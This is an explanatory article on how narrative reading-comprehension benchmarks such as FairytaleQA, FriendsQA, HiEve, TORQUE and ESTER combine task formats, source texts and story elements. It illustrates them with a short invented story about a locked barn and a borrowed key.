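# Reading-comprehension benchmarks for stories: how task format, source text and story element are combined

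## What a story-reading test is made of

A narrative reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of stories and questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer program, now almost always a language model, understands a story. The program receives all or part of a story, then picks an answer from a list, fills a gap, writes its own answer or summarises the text. A person or a second program compares the response with an answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct. Schoolchildren take similar tests, and one early benchmark, assembled by Lynette Hirschman and colleagues in 1999, used 120 stories written for third to sixth graders. The team's own system reached 30 to 40 percent accuracy that year.

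Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, write the general task as a function, a = f(p, q), where p is a passage, q a question about it and a the answer. They also require that most native speakers agree that the question concerns the passage and that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant. This agreement is easy to get on where a character was standing but much harder to get on why she lied, and stories raise many questions about motive.

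An item is a question or prompt together with its reference answer, the answer that the benchmark's makers accept. The source text is the story, or the part of a story, that the item is about. The makers choose a task format (the form of the required response), a source of stories (such as children's tales or film scripts) and the story elements that the items ask about. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*, list existing datasets under these three headings.

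Researchers have often classified tests by format alone, usually as cloze (restoring something removed from a text), multiple choice, copying a span of words from the passage, or free answer. Zeng and colleagues point out that these classes overlap, since a cloze test may offer a list of candidates for the gap. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious objection in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, which is that a format determines how to test but not what to test. They complain that test makers look for questions that seem difficult and never write down what a reader of the passage ought to know.

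The choices also constrain one another. If answers must be copied from the passage, questions can't ask about events or motives that the passage only implies. Content also influences format. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of work that applies narrative theory to language models, theories that treat a property of stories as a matter of degree lead to numerical scores, while theories that sort stories or characters into kinds lead to labels.

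### Stories and expository texts

A narrative is a text in which agents act and events follow one another in time and by cause. Scholars have not agreed on a minimum that every narrative must meet. Piper, So and Bamman (2021), in *Narrative Theory for Computational Narrative Understanding*, propose one with eight parts: a teller, a way of telling, a recipient and an occasion, and then, inside the story, an agent who does something, at some place and time, for some reason, possibly to somebody else. (They count the actions as one part and the place, the time, the reason and the possible "somebody" among the others, which makes ten by a strict count.) A text may leave several of these unstated, and they treat being a narrative as a matter of degree. Here is a small invented example that meets the definition:

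> Ilse locked the goats in the barn and put the key in her coat. Her brother Jon borrowed the coat and left for the ferry. At noon the river rose. Ilse could not open the barn, so she broke its window and let the goats out. At dusk Jon found the key in the coat. He said nothing and mended the window that night.

An expository text informs the reader about a topic and is held together by concepts and arguments. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, use the example of a text about the human circulatory system, with sections on the location of the heart, its structure, its valves, the blood vessels and the circulation of the blood. The text has no characters with goals. Swapping its first two sections would not change what it says about the heart, whereas moving Jon's discovery of the key to the morning would change the story by making him guiltier.

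People bring different knowledge to stories and expository texts. Readers of a story can tell that a character will feel hurt when her friends leave her out of a party, even if the author doesn't mention it, but they often have no comparable knowledge to bring to an essay on heart valves. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason to expect stories to be easier. It pooled 150 comparisons from experiments with more than 33,000 participants and found that people understood and remembered stories better, by 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). The individual results varied enormously, and the memory studies showed signs of publication bias. The comprehension studies showed no such signs, and the advantage for stories in them was 0.48. These findings don't automatically apply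 to language models, but they matter to test makers, who can expect human readers to agree about much that a story leaves out. Some texts also fall into both categories, such as narrative journalism, which informs readers by telling a story.

### Four elements, two scopes

Sang and colleagues sort the items of narrative tests by which of four story elements an item targets and by how much text a reader must connect to answer it.

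Language-processing researchers usually use "event" to mean a verb with its participants, as in "Ilse broke the window", but in everyday speech it may mean a whole scene or plotline, such as the rescue of the goats. Sang and colleagues include both, along with relations between events, such as whether one came before, caused or was part of another.

Characters are the people, animals and other creatures that act in the story. Items about them cover their roles, goals, relationships, emotions and personality. Setting includes time and place, as well as historical circumstances and mood, which readers gather from details scattered across the text.

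Functional structure, the least familiar of the four, is the role a passage plays in the whole story, such as complication, turning point or resolution. It differs from a script, which lists the events that normally make up a situation (such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant), because any kind of event can play a given role. In the goat story, the rising river is the complication. The broken window resolves it but causes a second, smaller problem that Jon deals with after dark.

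The other dimension is scope. An item has local scope if one passage is enough to answer it, and global scope if the reader must combine distant parts of the story. Scope varies independently of the element. A question about what Ilse did to the window can be answered from one sentence, but a question about why she could not open the barn takes three, because the reader has to work out that the key was in a coat that was no longer in the house. Four elements and two scopes give a grid of eight cells, and in 2022 Sang and colleagues could put an existing task in seven of them. Finding place names in novels, for example, is a local setting task, and guessing which character is speaking in a television script is a global character task. They knew of no benchmark for global setting, which would ask about the historical background of a whole story.

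Sang and colleagues place the detection of turning points in film plots in the local row of the grid, but elsewhere they write that existing tests of functional structure examine the global level. Both descriptions make sense, since a turning point occupies one passage but a reader can recognise it only in the context of the rest of the plot. It therefore seems safer to assign a scope to each item than to a whole dataset.

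A story has more than these four elements. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty aspects of narrative understanding, many of which concern how a story is told, including point of view, style and the way a narrator releases information. In the goat story, an alert reader can work out from the second sentence that Jon has left with the key, well before Ilse needs it. The slight suspense this creates belongs to none of the four elements. *NarraBench* also adds a middle scale between local and global, for features such as suspense that depend on a sequence in time.

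### The theories underneath

The idea of scope comes from a theory of human reading. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) break a text into propositions, units of meaning that each consist of a predicate and the things it applies to, such as (LOCK, ILSE, GOATS). These propositions and the relations between them form the microstructure. Because working memory is small, the reader takes in a few propositions at a time, keeps some of them in mind and looks for a link to the next batch in something they share. The first two sentences of the goat story connect through the coat. "At noon the river rose" shares nothing with either, so on this theory the reader searches back through the text, finds no link and infers one, perhaps that the barn stands near the water. The macrostructure is the gist, which three rules derive from the microstructure. Deletion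 drops any proposition that isn't needed to interpret later ones, which allows it to drop the hour of the flood but not the key in the coat. Generalization replaces a series with its common class, so if Ilse had locked up goats, sheep and a donkey, the gist would be that she locked up the animals. Construction replaces several facts with the larger one they normally belong to, so "Ilse broke the window and let the goats out" becomes "Ilse rescued the goats."

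The choice of elements owes more to the situation model, a reader's mental picture of what a text describes, as distinct from a memory of its words. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) illustrates it with a 1972 experiment. People who had heard that three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath "them" often believed later that they had heard "beneath it". Both wordings describe the same scene, because a fish beneath the log is also beneath the turtles on it. People rarely made the mistake when the turtles rested beside the log, where the two wordings describe different scenes. Zwaan, Langston and Graesser developed the idea for stories in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). They proposed that readers connect events along five dimensions: time, space, characters, cause and the characters' goals. A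 new event is easier to fit into the model when it shares more of these dimensions with what is already there, and Kintsch and Rawson report early results in which reading times fell as the number of shared dimensions rose. A reader with such a model knows that the key was with Jon at noon, although no sentence says so. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence, however, that people keep track of locations unless asked to, so a question about setting may test something that an ordinary reader would not have tracked.

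### One question for each element

The table gives one item on the goat story for each of the four elements.

| Story element | Question | Reference answer | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What did Ilse do when she could not open the barn? | She broke its window and let the goats out. | Local |
| Character | Why did Jon say nothing about the key? | He had carried it off with the coat and did not want to admit it. | Global |
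| Setting | Where did Ilse lock the goats? | In the barn. | Local |
| Functional structure | Which event turns the locked barn into a problem? | The rise of the river. | Global |

A reader can copy the answer about the goats from the first sentence. The question repeats three words from that sentence, so a program that looked for the sentence most similar to the question would find it without understanding anything about goats or barns.

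The text doesn't explain why Jon said nothing. To infer a reason, a reader first has to see that the key left with the coat, and that Ilse broke the window because she didn't have the key when the water came. The reader then has to infer that Jon worked this out when he found the key at dusk. The mending is the best clue to how he felt about it, because people often repair what they feel responsible for. Working out where the key was mostly takes what Kintsch and Rawson call text-based inferences, which combine information in the text. Understanding Jon's conscience mostly takes knowledge-based inferences, which draw on what the reader already knows.

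Dunietz and colleagues make such "why" questions more exact by reading each one as a contrast, such as "Why did Jon keep quiet instead of telling Ilse?" A full answer about a motive then gives the consequences the character foresees and ends with a preference. In their example, a dog called Rover runs indoors when it rains because he will stay dry there, and he prefers being dry to being wet. For Jon, the answer might be that if he tells Ilse, she will know he broke the window, and he would prefer that she didn't.

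Jon might also think that a mended window is apology enough, or want to avoid a quarrel so late in the day. Hamilton and colleagues class the location of a moment in a story as deterministic, with a single correct answer, and a character's motivation as perspectival, with a range of acceptable answers that depends on context. By that standard, a fair grader would have to accept several explanations of Jon's motive besides the reference answer in the table, but only the barn as the location of the goats.

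## Deciding which parts of a story to ask about

Question writers need more than a list of story elements. Given "character" and the goat story, one writer might ask who borrowed the coat and another whether Jon is a coward. To get comparable questions from both, a test maker has to turn each element into a rule about what to ask and what counts as a good answer.

One influential set of rules comes from research on children. *Assessing narrative comprehension in young children* (Paris and Paris, 2003) describes a test for 5- to 8-year-olds that used picture books without words, because many of the children could not read yet. In the first book, a family's new cleaning robot goes out of control after the daughter pulls out its wires. Each child looked through the book, retold the story and then answered ten questions. Five covered explicit information: the characters, the setting, the initiating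 event (the girl pulls out the wires), the problem and the outcome. The other five required inferences about feelings, causes, dialogue, what would happen next and the theme. For the theme, the children had to say what they would tell a friend's father who was about to bring home a robot.

An appropriate answer based on a single picture earned 1 point, and one that connected several pictures earned 2. A child who thought the girl was cleaning the robot got 0 points, one who thought she was going to tie the cords into a bow got 1, and one who said that without this picture we wouldn't know why the robot was acting up got 2. The second point therefore required global scope, even on the "explicit" questions. Two trained raters agreed on an average of 97 percent of the scores.

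The 158 children in the first study did slightly better on the explicit questions (6.98 points out of 10) than on the implicit ones (6.23), but scores varied much more from question to question. About 73 percent got full marks for the causal question and only 45 percent for the setting, the reverse of what one might expect. The causal question was why the family got the robot, which is easy to guess, while full marks for the setting required more than one location. An item's difficulty seems to depend at least as much on the particular question and its marking scheme as on the story element.

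### Seven types of question for fairy tales

Xu, Ritchie and colleagues drew on this research to build FairytaleQA, a benchmark of 10,580 questions on 278 fairy tales (*Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, 2022). Each question belongs to one of seven types.

| Type | What the answer should give | Example from the dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What a character does, or details of it | What did the cook do after she opened the hamper? | 31.6% |
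| Causal relationship | The earlier event that caused the one in the question | Why did the two mice come tumbling in, squeaking, and laughing? | 27.8% |
| Character | Who a character is or what he or she is like | How did the man's daughter look? | 11.1% |
| Feeling | A character's emotion or reaction to an event | How did the princess feel in her new home? | 9.7% |
| Outcome resolution | The event that an earlier event led to | What happened to Timmy after he got in the hamper? | 9.3% |
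| Setting | The place or time of an event | Where did the man and his wife and two girls live? | 6.0% |
| Prediction | An unknown outcome that the text allows a reader to foresee | How will the other animals treat the duckling? | 4.6% |

Six of these types have counterparts among the ten questions about the robot. "Action" is new, while dialogue, theme and the two questions about functional structure (the initiating event and the problem) are gone. Xu's team defined "outcome resolution" by cause alone, so it doesn't test functional structure either, despite its name. Timmy's trip in the hamper would count as an outcome at any point in the tale. Sorted by the four story elements, roughly 73 percent of FairytaleQA is about events, 21 percent about characters, 6 percent about setting and none about functional structure. The split is rough because some "why" questions concern motives, which belong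 with character. The dataset also covers only what happens in a story and largely ignores how the story is told, as *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* points out.

Each question is also labelled explicit or implicit. The answer to an explicit question is a phrase in the text, whereas an implicit question requires the reader to reword something or make an inference. Explicit questions make up 74.5 percent of the dataset. Paris and Paris had tied this distinction to the topic, so questions about feelings were always implicit, but FairytaleQA labels the two independently. One tale states that a girl was terrified by an old woman's teeth, so the question of how she felt is explicit. In another, a princess gets a pair of horns, and readers have to infer that she was upset, angry or horrified.

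Explicit questions aren't always easy. "Who will the foreign doctor turn out to be?" counts as explicit because the answer, "the lad", appears in the text, although the reader has to guess that the doctor is the lad. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairytaleQA*, each question is also labelled "local" if it relates to one section of a tale or "summary" if it relates to several.

Five people with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science wrote the questions, supervised by three literacy experts. They trained for two weeks, practising on the same five stories and discussing their disagreements. They worked through the tales in sections of about 150 words and wrote open questions, avoiding yes-or-no ones. For explicit questions, they copied the shortest phrase from the story that answered the question, and for implicit ones they wrote at least two possible answers. Two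 annotators checked every question and answer, and a supervising expert checked a tenth of them again.

Xu's team didn't calculate kappa, a common statistic for how far annotators agree beyond chance, because they had asked the annotators to vary their language. But two people can independently label the same question however it is phrased. The team reports that all five annotators wrote questions of similar length and reading level, in similar proportions of each type. Similar proportions don't show that the annotators would give the same question the same label, so the reliability of the labels remains uncertain. For the 46 stories set aside for validation and testing, another annotator answered every question and found all of them answerable. The dataset card also lists a second explicit-or-implicit label for these stories, so anyone with the data could measure agreement on that label.

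The team also tried 11 questions about one story on 120 children in kindergarten or younger. The results were internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha 0.83) and correlated at 0.76 with scores on a vocabulary test. That correlation may partly mean that children with larger vocabularies gave better answers. The 11 questions are also a very small sample of the full set of 10,580.

### Why a request for variety gave an uneven mix

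Xu's team asked for a diverse set of questions covering all seven types, but action and causal questions make up 59 percent of the total. The team set no quotas for types and only made sure that the annotators averaged two or three questions per section. The average tale has 12 action questions and 11 causal ones, but only about two on setting and fewer than two that ask for a prediction.

The question writers worked section by section, which probably explains much of this. Nearly every section of a fairy tale contains new actions, but the story may stay in the same castle for pages. Once a question writer has asked where it takes place, there is little left to ask about the setting. A prediction question needs an outcome that is still open but foreseeable, and many paragraphs have none.

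The mix of question types also partly reflects the annotators' taste. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *It is AI's Turn to Ask Humans a Question*, used FairytaleQA to build a program that writes questions for children. They noticed that the experts uniformly preferred certain types, perhaps because they were thinking about what young children need to learn. They also observed that the answers to action, causal, outcome and prediction questions generally describe an action event. An annotator could therefore vary her questions across four of the seven types and still ask only about the plot. Explicit questions may make up a large share because copying one phrase takes less work than composing two answers.

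Test makers now also give such rules to language models. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), a benchmark of stories in Amharic, prompts a model to write questions about important aspects of a story, such as characters, events, causes, motivations and outcomes, and to avoid surface-level questions, such as the colour of the sky. The story must also state or directly support the correct answer, without "inferential leaps". These rules conflict over motives, which stories often leave unstated. Applied strictly, the second rule would exclude a question about why Jon said nothing about the key.

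### Scores by question type

Every question has a type, so Xu's team could report results by type. The table shows their 2022 scores for people and for BART, a 2019 language model that the team trained further on FairytaleQA. Scores are in ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

| Type | BART, validation | People, validation | BART, test | People, test |
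|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.720 | 0.804 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Setting | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.696 | 0.755 |
| Action | 0.601 | 0.716 | 0.608 | 0.710 |
| Feeling | 0.517 | 0.453 | 0.508 | 0.533 |
| Outcome resolution | 0.423 | 0.645 | 0.486 | 0.574 |
| Causal relationship | 0.422 | 0.570 | 0.432 | 0.589 |
| Prediction | 0.377 | 0.605 | 0.300 | 0.366 |

The human scores understate human performance. Xu's team obtained them by comparing one annotator's answer with another's, so if one wrote "upset" and the other "angry", the score was zero even though both were right. This mostly lowers the scores on implicit questions. On the test stories, people scored 0.750 on explicit questions and 0.330 on implicit ones, compared with 0.620 and 0.286 for BART.

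Using the validation stories, Xu and colleagues put the human lead at 15 to 20 points on causal, outcome and prediction questions. On the test stories, the lead was 16 points for causal questions but only 9 for outcomes and 7 for predictions. They also reported that BART beat people on questions about feelings, but people were slightly ahead on the test stories. These differences may be due to small samples, since the test stories have only 65 prediction questions and 106 about feelings. I would trust only the causal gap, which is about the same in both sets and rests on almost 300 questions in each, and even that with caution, because the comparison is based on shared words.

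Xu's team suggested that BART did well on feelings because the tales state them openly, but a later study casts doubt on this. In *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control*, Leite and Lopes Cardoso (2025) gave the training and validation questions to five older models and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty. (The numbers of test questions above are the totals minus their training and validation counts.) The hardest level contained 68 percent of the prediction questions, 66 percent of those about feelings and 54 percent of the causal ones, but only 12 percent of those about character or setting. The models were trained to extract answers from a passage, so questions about feelings should have been easy for them if the tales usually named the feelings. BART may instead have learned the usual words for feelings during training. A version trained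 on a different benchmark, NarrativeQA, scored only 0.301 on feelings in the test stories.

Newer models do far better. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on FairytaleQA in June 2026 with six systems that find relevant material in a story and pass it to the model. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4, accepted 89 percent of the answers with the best system and 58 percent with the worst. The language model was the same each time, so much of the difference must come from what the systems retrieved and how they used it. The judge accepts answers in different words, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 2022 scores. They are also overall scores, so they don't show whether questions about causes and predictions are still the hardest.

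### Listing what a reader should know

NarrativeQA's crowd workers had a much looser instruction, to write questions as if to "test students". Xu's team attribute gaps in the dataset's coverage to this instruction, and they have some indirect evidence. When they trained BART to write questions, the version trained on NarrativeQA began 70 percent of them with "what", compared with 42 percent for the human experts, and wrote half as many "why" questions as the experts. But the FairytaleQA annotators also had instructions to imagine that they were testing schoolchildren. Unlike the crowd workers, they had seven defined question types, two weeks of training and colleagues who checked their work.

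Dunietz and colleagues object to the whole idea of borrowing from tests for people. A teacher has no reason to ask whether the goats were still in the barn at noon, because every pupil knows that they were. People who write questions tend to skip such facts, and a machine may lack exactly these. Dunietz's team would therefore begin with a list of what a reader should know about the story, and only then write questions to cover the list. Their "template of understanding" has four parts:

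- **Space:** where people and things are over time, and where events happen.
- **Time:** which events happen, in what order, and how long states last.
- **Cause:** how events and states mechanically lead to others.
- **Motive:** how beliefs, desires and emotions lead characters to act.

For the goat story, the entries on space would record that the key went from Ilse's hand into the coat and then left the farm with Jon, and that the goats were in the barn until Ilse broke the window. Dunietz's team offer the template as a minimum and leave out other things a reader might understand, such as the story's message.

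Five annotators tried this on 12 stories. They agreed more about space when they sketched each scene first. They mostly gave the same causes and motives but divided them into steps differently. Dunietz's team suggest combining such lists by weighting each fact according to how many annotators included it.

They then wrote 201 multiple-choice questions on two stories from a collection of English exams for Chinese students, or about 100 per story, compared with an average of 38 per tale in FairytaleQA. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways. On a stricter count, they gave credit only if every version was answered correctly. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 82 percent on the exams' own questions. It scored 37 percent on the new ones, where guessing would score 15 percent, and 20 percent on the stricter count. Two colleagues without technical degrees averaged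 93 percent on the stricter count.

The drop doesn't prove that the exams had missed the important content, because Dunietz's team also wrote wrong options that borrowed words from the passage, which would have made the test harder whatever it asked about. Their method also produced an uneven mix, with 71 percent of the questions about causes or motives, because a location takes one line to record while an explanation breaks down into many facts, each of which got a question. The method's advantage is that anyone can compare the questions with the list and see what is missing.

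This method takes a great deal of work and produces many dull questions. FairytaleQA's method is much easier to apply to hundreds of stories, and its questions are closer to what a teacher would ask. A sensible compromise would be to list the facts first and have trained writers write questions about a sample of them, with a quota for each type of fact. The list must also suit the medium. *CogME* (2021), a scheme for testing whether machines understand video stories, builds on the idea of a template but argues that video needs quite different templates from written text.

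### Three questions about the goats

The two sets of rules give different labels to the same questions.

| Question | Reference answer | FairytaleQA type | Answer in the text? | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Jon find the key? | At dusk. | Setting | Explicit | Time |
| Why could Ilse not open the barn? | Jon had taken the key away in the coat. | Causal relationship | Implicit | Cause |
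| Why did Jon mend the window? | He felt guilty. | Causal relationship or feeling | Implicit | Motive |

The question about the window is ambiguous. It begins with "why", which FairytaleQA's rules give as typical of causal questions, but the reference answer is an emotion. If the reference answer were "Ilse had to break it because he took the key", the same question would be plainly causal. Most annotators would probably go by the "why". A model that understood Jon's guilt would then gain credit for causal relationships, while its score for feelings would depend on simpler questions about how somebody felt. The makers could avoid this by allowing two labels, or by basing the label on what the answer must contain.

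The template from Dunietz's team avoids the problem, because a full account of a motive includes both the guilt and the events that led to it. But the template has no obvious place for a feeling that leads to no action, such as Ilse's relief once the goats were out.

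## Choosing the stories: children's tales, novels, scripts, news and everyday accounts

However good the rules for writing questions are, a benchmark can only test what its stories contain. A test of whether a model understands guilt needs texts in which somebody feels guilty, and a test of global scope needs texts longer than the 64-word goat story. The source also affects what the model has learned about a story before the test, whether the test makers may publish the text and how long annotators need to read it.

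The sources differ most in length. ROCStories consists of everyday stories of five sentences each, while SagaScale uses whole novels that average more than 250,000 tokens (roughly 190,000 English words). MCScript's accounts of ordinary activities and FairytaleQA's fairy tales fall between these extremes. FriendsQA (Yang and Choi, 2019) uses scenes from a television comedy, and HiEve (Glavaš, Šnajder and colleagues) uses short news articles.

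| Source | Example | Length of one text | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday story | ROCStories | 5 sentences | Likely next events | No room for subplots |
| Everyday account | MCScript | About 200 words | Knowledge of routines | Often predictable |
| News | HiEve | About 330 tokens | Relations between events | Little about inner life |
| Script | FriendsQA | One scene, at least 5 speeches | Dialogue and speakers | Few actions, no thoughts |
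| Children's tale | FairytaleQA | Roughly 2,000 to 3,000 words | Goals and feelings | Familiar plots |
| Novel | SagaScale | More than 250,000 tokens | Global scope | Slow to read, often famous |

### Tales, novels and everyday accounts

Children's tales usually have a few characters who say what they want and soon run into a problem. The language is simple, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from a misread sentence. This makes tales a good source for questions about motives, feelings and functional structure. But tales also follow conventions, so a model trained on hundreds of them can predict that the youngest son will succeed where his brothers failed, and answer a question about the outcome correctly without having read the story.

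A novel has room for subplots, for characters who change and for a narrator who is mistaken or dishonest. If Jon told the goat story at that length, he could leave out the key until the last chapter, and a good question would ask what he had been hiding. But an annotator reading 250 words a minute needs more than twelve hours to finish a 190,000-word novel, before writing any questions. Sang and colleagues think this is why most question-answering benchmarks use short stories or ask about snippets of long ones. Using excerpts saves time but loses the subplots that made the novel worth choosing.

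Everyday accounts leave out what everybody knows. Someone describing how she baked a cake may go straight from mixing the batter to eating the cake, leaving the reader to infer that she put it in the oven. A question about the missing step tests knowledge of routines, and a model with that knowledge can answer it without the account. Questions about departures from the routine, such as a broken oven and a helpful neighbour, are more useful. Accounts of memorable personal experiences also suit questions about functional structure, because people like to talk about things that went wrong. Sang and colleagues list a 2014 dataset by Ouyang and McKeown that uses such accounts to test whether a program can find the complication.

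Copyright pushes test makers towards old texts. In the United States, books published before 1931 are free to use in 2026, so a dataset can include a novel by Dickens. But models have probably been trained on many copies of these books, and on essays about them, and can reproduce parts of some. The plot of a recent novel is less likely to have appeared in the training data, but test makers need permission to distribute the text. ROCStories and MCScript avoided both problems by using new stories that people were paid to write. This is much less affordable for a novel than for a five-sentence story, and once the stories are online, they can enter the training data of later models.

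### Scripts and FriendsQA

A script tells its story mostly through speech. It names the speaker of every line, which makes questions about who said what easy to write and grade. Thoughts are missing unless a character voices them, and stage directions describe actions in a few words.

Yang and Choi took 1,222 scenes from the first four seasons of *Friends*, leaving out any with fewer than five speeches. Crowd workers who passed a quiz on a scene wrote questions about it of at least four of six kinds (who, what, when, where, why and how) and marked the answers in the transcript. An answer could be a phrase, a speaker's name or a whole speech. In a second round, annotators corrected the answers, fixed unclear questions and rephrased the questions. The team dropped first-round questions that had needed a major revision or whose two sets of answers barely overlapped, which left 10,610 questions.

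The answers from the two rounds had a word overlap (F1) of 82 percent, and 54 percent were identical. The overlap was 71 percent before the team removed the questions with poor agreement, so the higher figure partly reflects that removal.

The four-kinds rule worked well, since "when" and "where" questions make up 32 percent of FriendsQA, whereas only 6 percent of FairytaleQA is about setting. But many of the "where" questions may be easy, because scripts tend to state the location at the start of a scene. In the paper's sample scene, the opening stage direction answers "Where are Joey and Chandler?" by placing them in the Central Perk café.

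BERT, a 2018 language model further trained on FriendsQA, found the exact answer to 66 percent of the "where" questions but only 27 percent of the "why" questions. Some of this gap arises because the answer to a "why" question is often a whole speech, which is harder to match exactly. But BERT also picked the right speech less often for "why" questions (60 percent) than for "where" questions (84 percent).

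When Yang and Choi examined 100 answers that shared no words with the reference answer, the most common problem was confusion about who was who. In one argument between the friends, "you" means the men in one line and the women in the next. Sarcasm is another difficulty. When Joey asks Chandler whether he made pancakes, Chandler replies, "Yeah, like there's any way I could ever do that," which a program will misread if it relies on the first word.

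In the sample scene, Joey says that he is having dinner with two women that evening, one of them Kathy, and Chandler gets upset. The reference answer to "Why is Chandler upset?" is the explanation Chandler gives, that dating an endless line of beautiful women must be unfulfilling for Joey. Viewers of the episode know that this is an excuse and that Chandler is in love with Kathy. A model that gave this real reason would be marked wrong, because the benchmark requires an answer copied from a single scene and the real reason is in other scenes. This seriously limits the benchmark as a test of how well models understand characters.

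Using one series also limits the range of people and situations. *Friends* has six main characters, and *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?* (2025) criticises another dataset from the same show for its fixed cast and lack of spontaneous speech. The show's fame is another drawback because many websites summarise its episodes. Other test makers use films, either as whole scripts (STAGE) or as subtitles in several languages (*CineSubBench*, 2026). Subtitles usually leave out the speakers' names, so the reader has to work out who is talking.

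### News: real events in the wrong order

Journalists usually start with the latest or most important event and add the background later. In a local paper, the goat story might become:

> A farmer smashed a barn window during Tuesday's flood to free her goats, a neighbour said. Her brother had left for the ferry that morning with the key in his coat.

The brother's departure happened first, but the article reports it last. To follow the article, a reader has to separate the order of events from the order in which they are reported. Annotators following the guidelines in *Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation* (2024) must do the same, marking what happened first in the real world regardless of the order in the article.

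The article also no longer supports the best question about Jon. He mended the window at night and said nothing, so the neighbour couldn't have told the reporter about it. News stories often report only what people did and said in public, and give their motives only when somebody states them.

The other difficulty is that the events are real, so a model's training data may already cover them, and the model may answer questions without using the article. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses this kind of knowledge to estimate where a model's training data end. It tracks changes in accuracy across 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered before the news events were first reported. Makers of reading tests can use articles published after the training data end, and new ones appear every day, but the next model may have been trained on those too.

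### Events inside events: HiEve

Glavaš and colleagues marked 100 news articles in 2014 to show which events were part of larger ones, as goals are part of a match and matches are part of a football championship. They counted one event as part of another only if the larger event contained it in both space and time. Argentina's revolution of 1943 took place during the Second World War but didn't count as part of it, because the war was being fought elsewhere. The fire of London struck the same city as the plague but didn't count as part of it, because the fire came afterwards.

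When an event was part of several larger ones, the annotators linked it to the smallest of them. In an article on Syria, "shooting" is part of "gunfights", which are part of a year-long "bloodshed", so a program can infer that the shooting was part of the bloodshed. The annotators marked about 10 links per article, and such inferences raised the total to 23.

The test of space and time seems too generous. The farmer smashed her window during the flood and in the flooded area, but few people would call this part of the flood.

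Two annotators spent about half an hour on each article, and their agreement on the links was 69 percent F1 in the 30 articles that both read. A simple classifier reached 58 percent. F1 suits this data because it gives no credit for pairs correctly marked as unrelated. Only 2,257 of the 29,956 pairs of events had a part-whole relation, so a program that always answered "no relation" would have been right more than 92 percent of the time.

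The part came before the whole in 1,145 of these pairs and after it in 1,112, so the order of mention did not indicate which event was the part. About three quarters of the links in HiEve joined events at most three sentences apart, but 11 percent spanned more than seven.

### Before, after and meanwhile: TORQUE

*TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests temporal order with 21,200 questions on about 3,200 two-sentence news passages. Earlier researchers had usually given every event a start and an end, then chosen the relation between two events from a fixed list, such as "before" or "overlaps". The 13 possible relations between two intervals don't cover events that might happen, never happened or happen every day. If an astronaut did "not follow" a normal career, for example, that event has no clear start or end. Ordinary questions can handle such cases, as in "What might the lion do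 before sleeping?" In a sample of 200 TORQUE questions, 94 were about relations that the fixed list couldn't express directly.

Crowd workers first marked all the events, meaning verbs and nouns such as "trapped" and "landslide". They then wrote questions and listed every event that answered each one. They also had to change the time words in their questions so that the answers changed. For example, given "He ate his breakfast and went out", a program asked what happened after he ate can pick "went" simply because it is the only other event. Asking what happened before he ate reveals this kind of guess, because the text mentions no earlier event.

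The team found that a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, gave the same answer, "a landslide", when asked what happened before, while and after a woman was trapped.

An answer on TORQUE is an exact match only if it lists all the right events and no others. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, gave exact matches for 51 percent of the questions after training on the dataset, while one of the paper's authors did so for 84.5 percent of a sample of only 100 questions. The gap was wider for groups of related questions. RoBERTa-large did well on every question in 34.5 percent of the groups, and the author did so in 82.5 percent.

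Newer models did not always do better. *Chaining Event Spans for Temporal Relation Grounding* (2025) reports that the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 31 percent after seeing three examples. This may be partly because it hadn't learned the annotators' conventions, which RoBERTa-large had learned from thousands of questions. *MAQInstruct* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the poor results of GPT-4 and Llama 2 on related tasks, where the event relations have intricate definitions. None of these scores are for the models of late 2026.

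Work on event order has since moved beyond two sentences. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tests models on full news articles, with questions about events that may be far apart. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to relations between intervals and also covers logical consistency and relative time in narratives.

### Five relations: ESTER

The order of events alone doesn't explain why they happened, so *ESTER* (Han, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,018 questions about five other relations between events. Its passages are three or four sentences long. The examples in the table come from an article about a political crisis in Albania.

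| Relation | Definition | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first event makes the second certain, according to the passage | Europe's plan to help Albania led to a meeting | 43% |
| Conditional | The first event helps the second but doesn't guarantee it | Sending troops could help Albania recover | 21% |
| Sub-event | One event is part of a larger one | Bringing in aid was part of the rescue effort | 16% |
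| Coreference | Two phrases describe the same event | "Pull back from the brink" and "getting back on to its feet" | 13% |
| Counterfactual | The second event may happen if the first does not | Without European support, rebels might oust the president | 7% |

The definition of a sub-event is stricter than in HiEve. The larger event must include the people and things involved in the smaller one, as well as its time and place, so smashing the window does not count as a sub-event of the flood.

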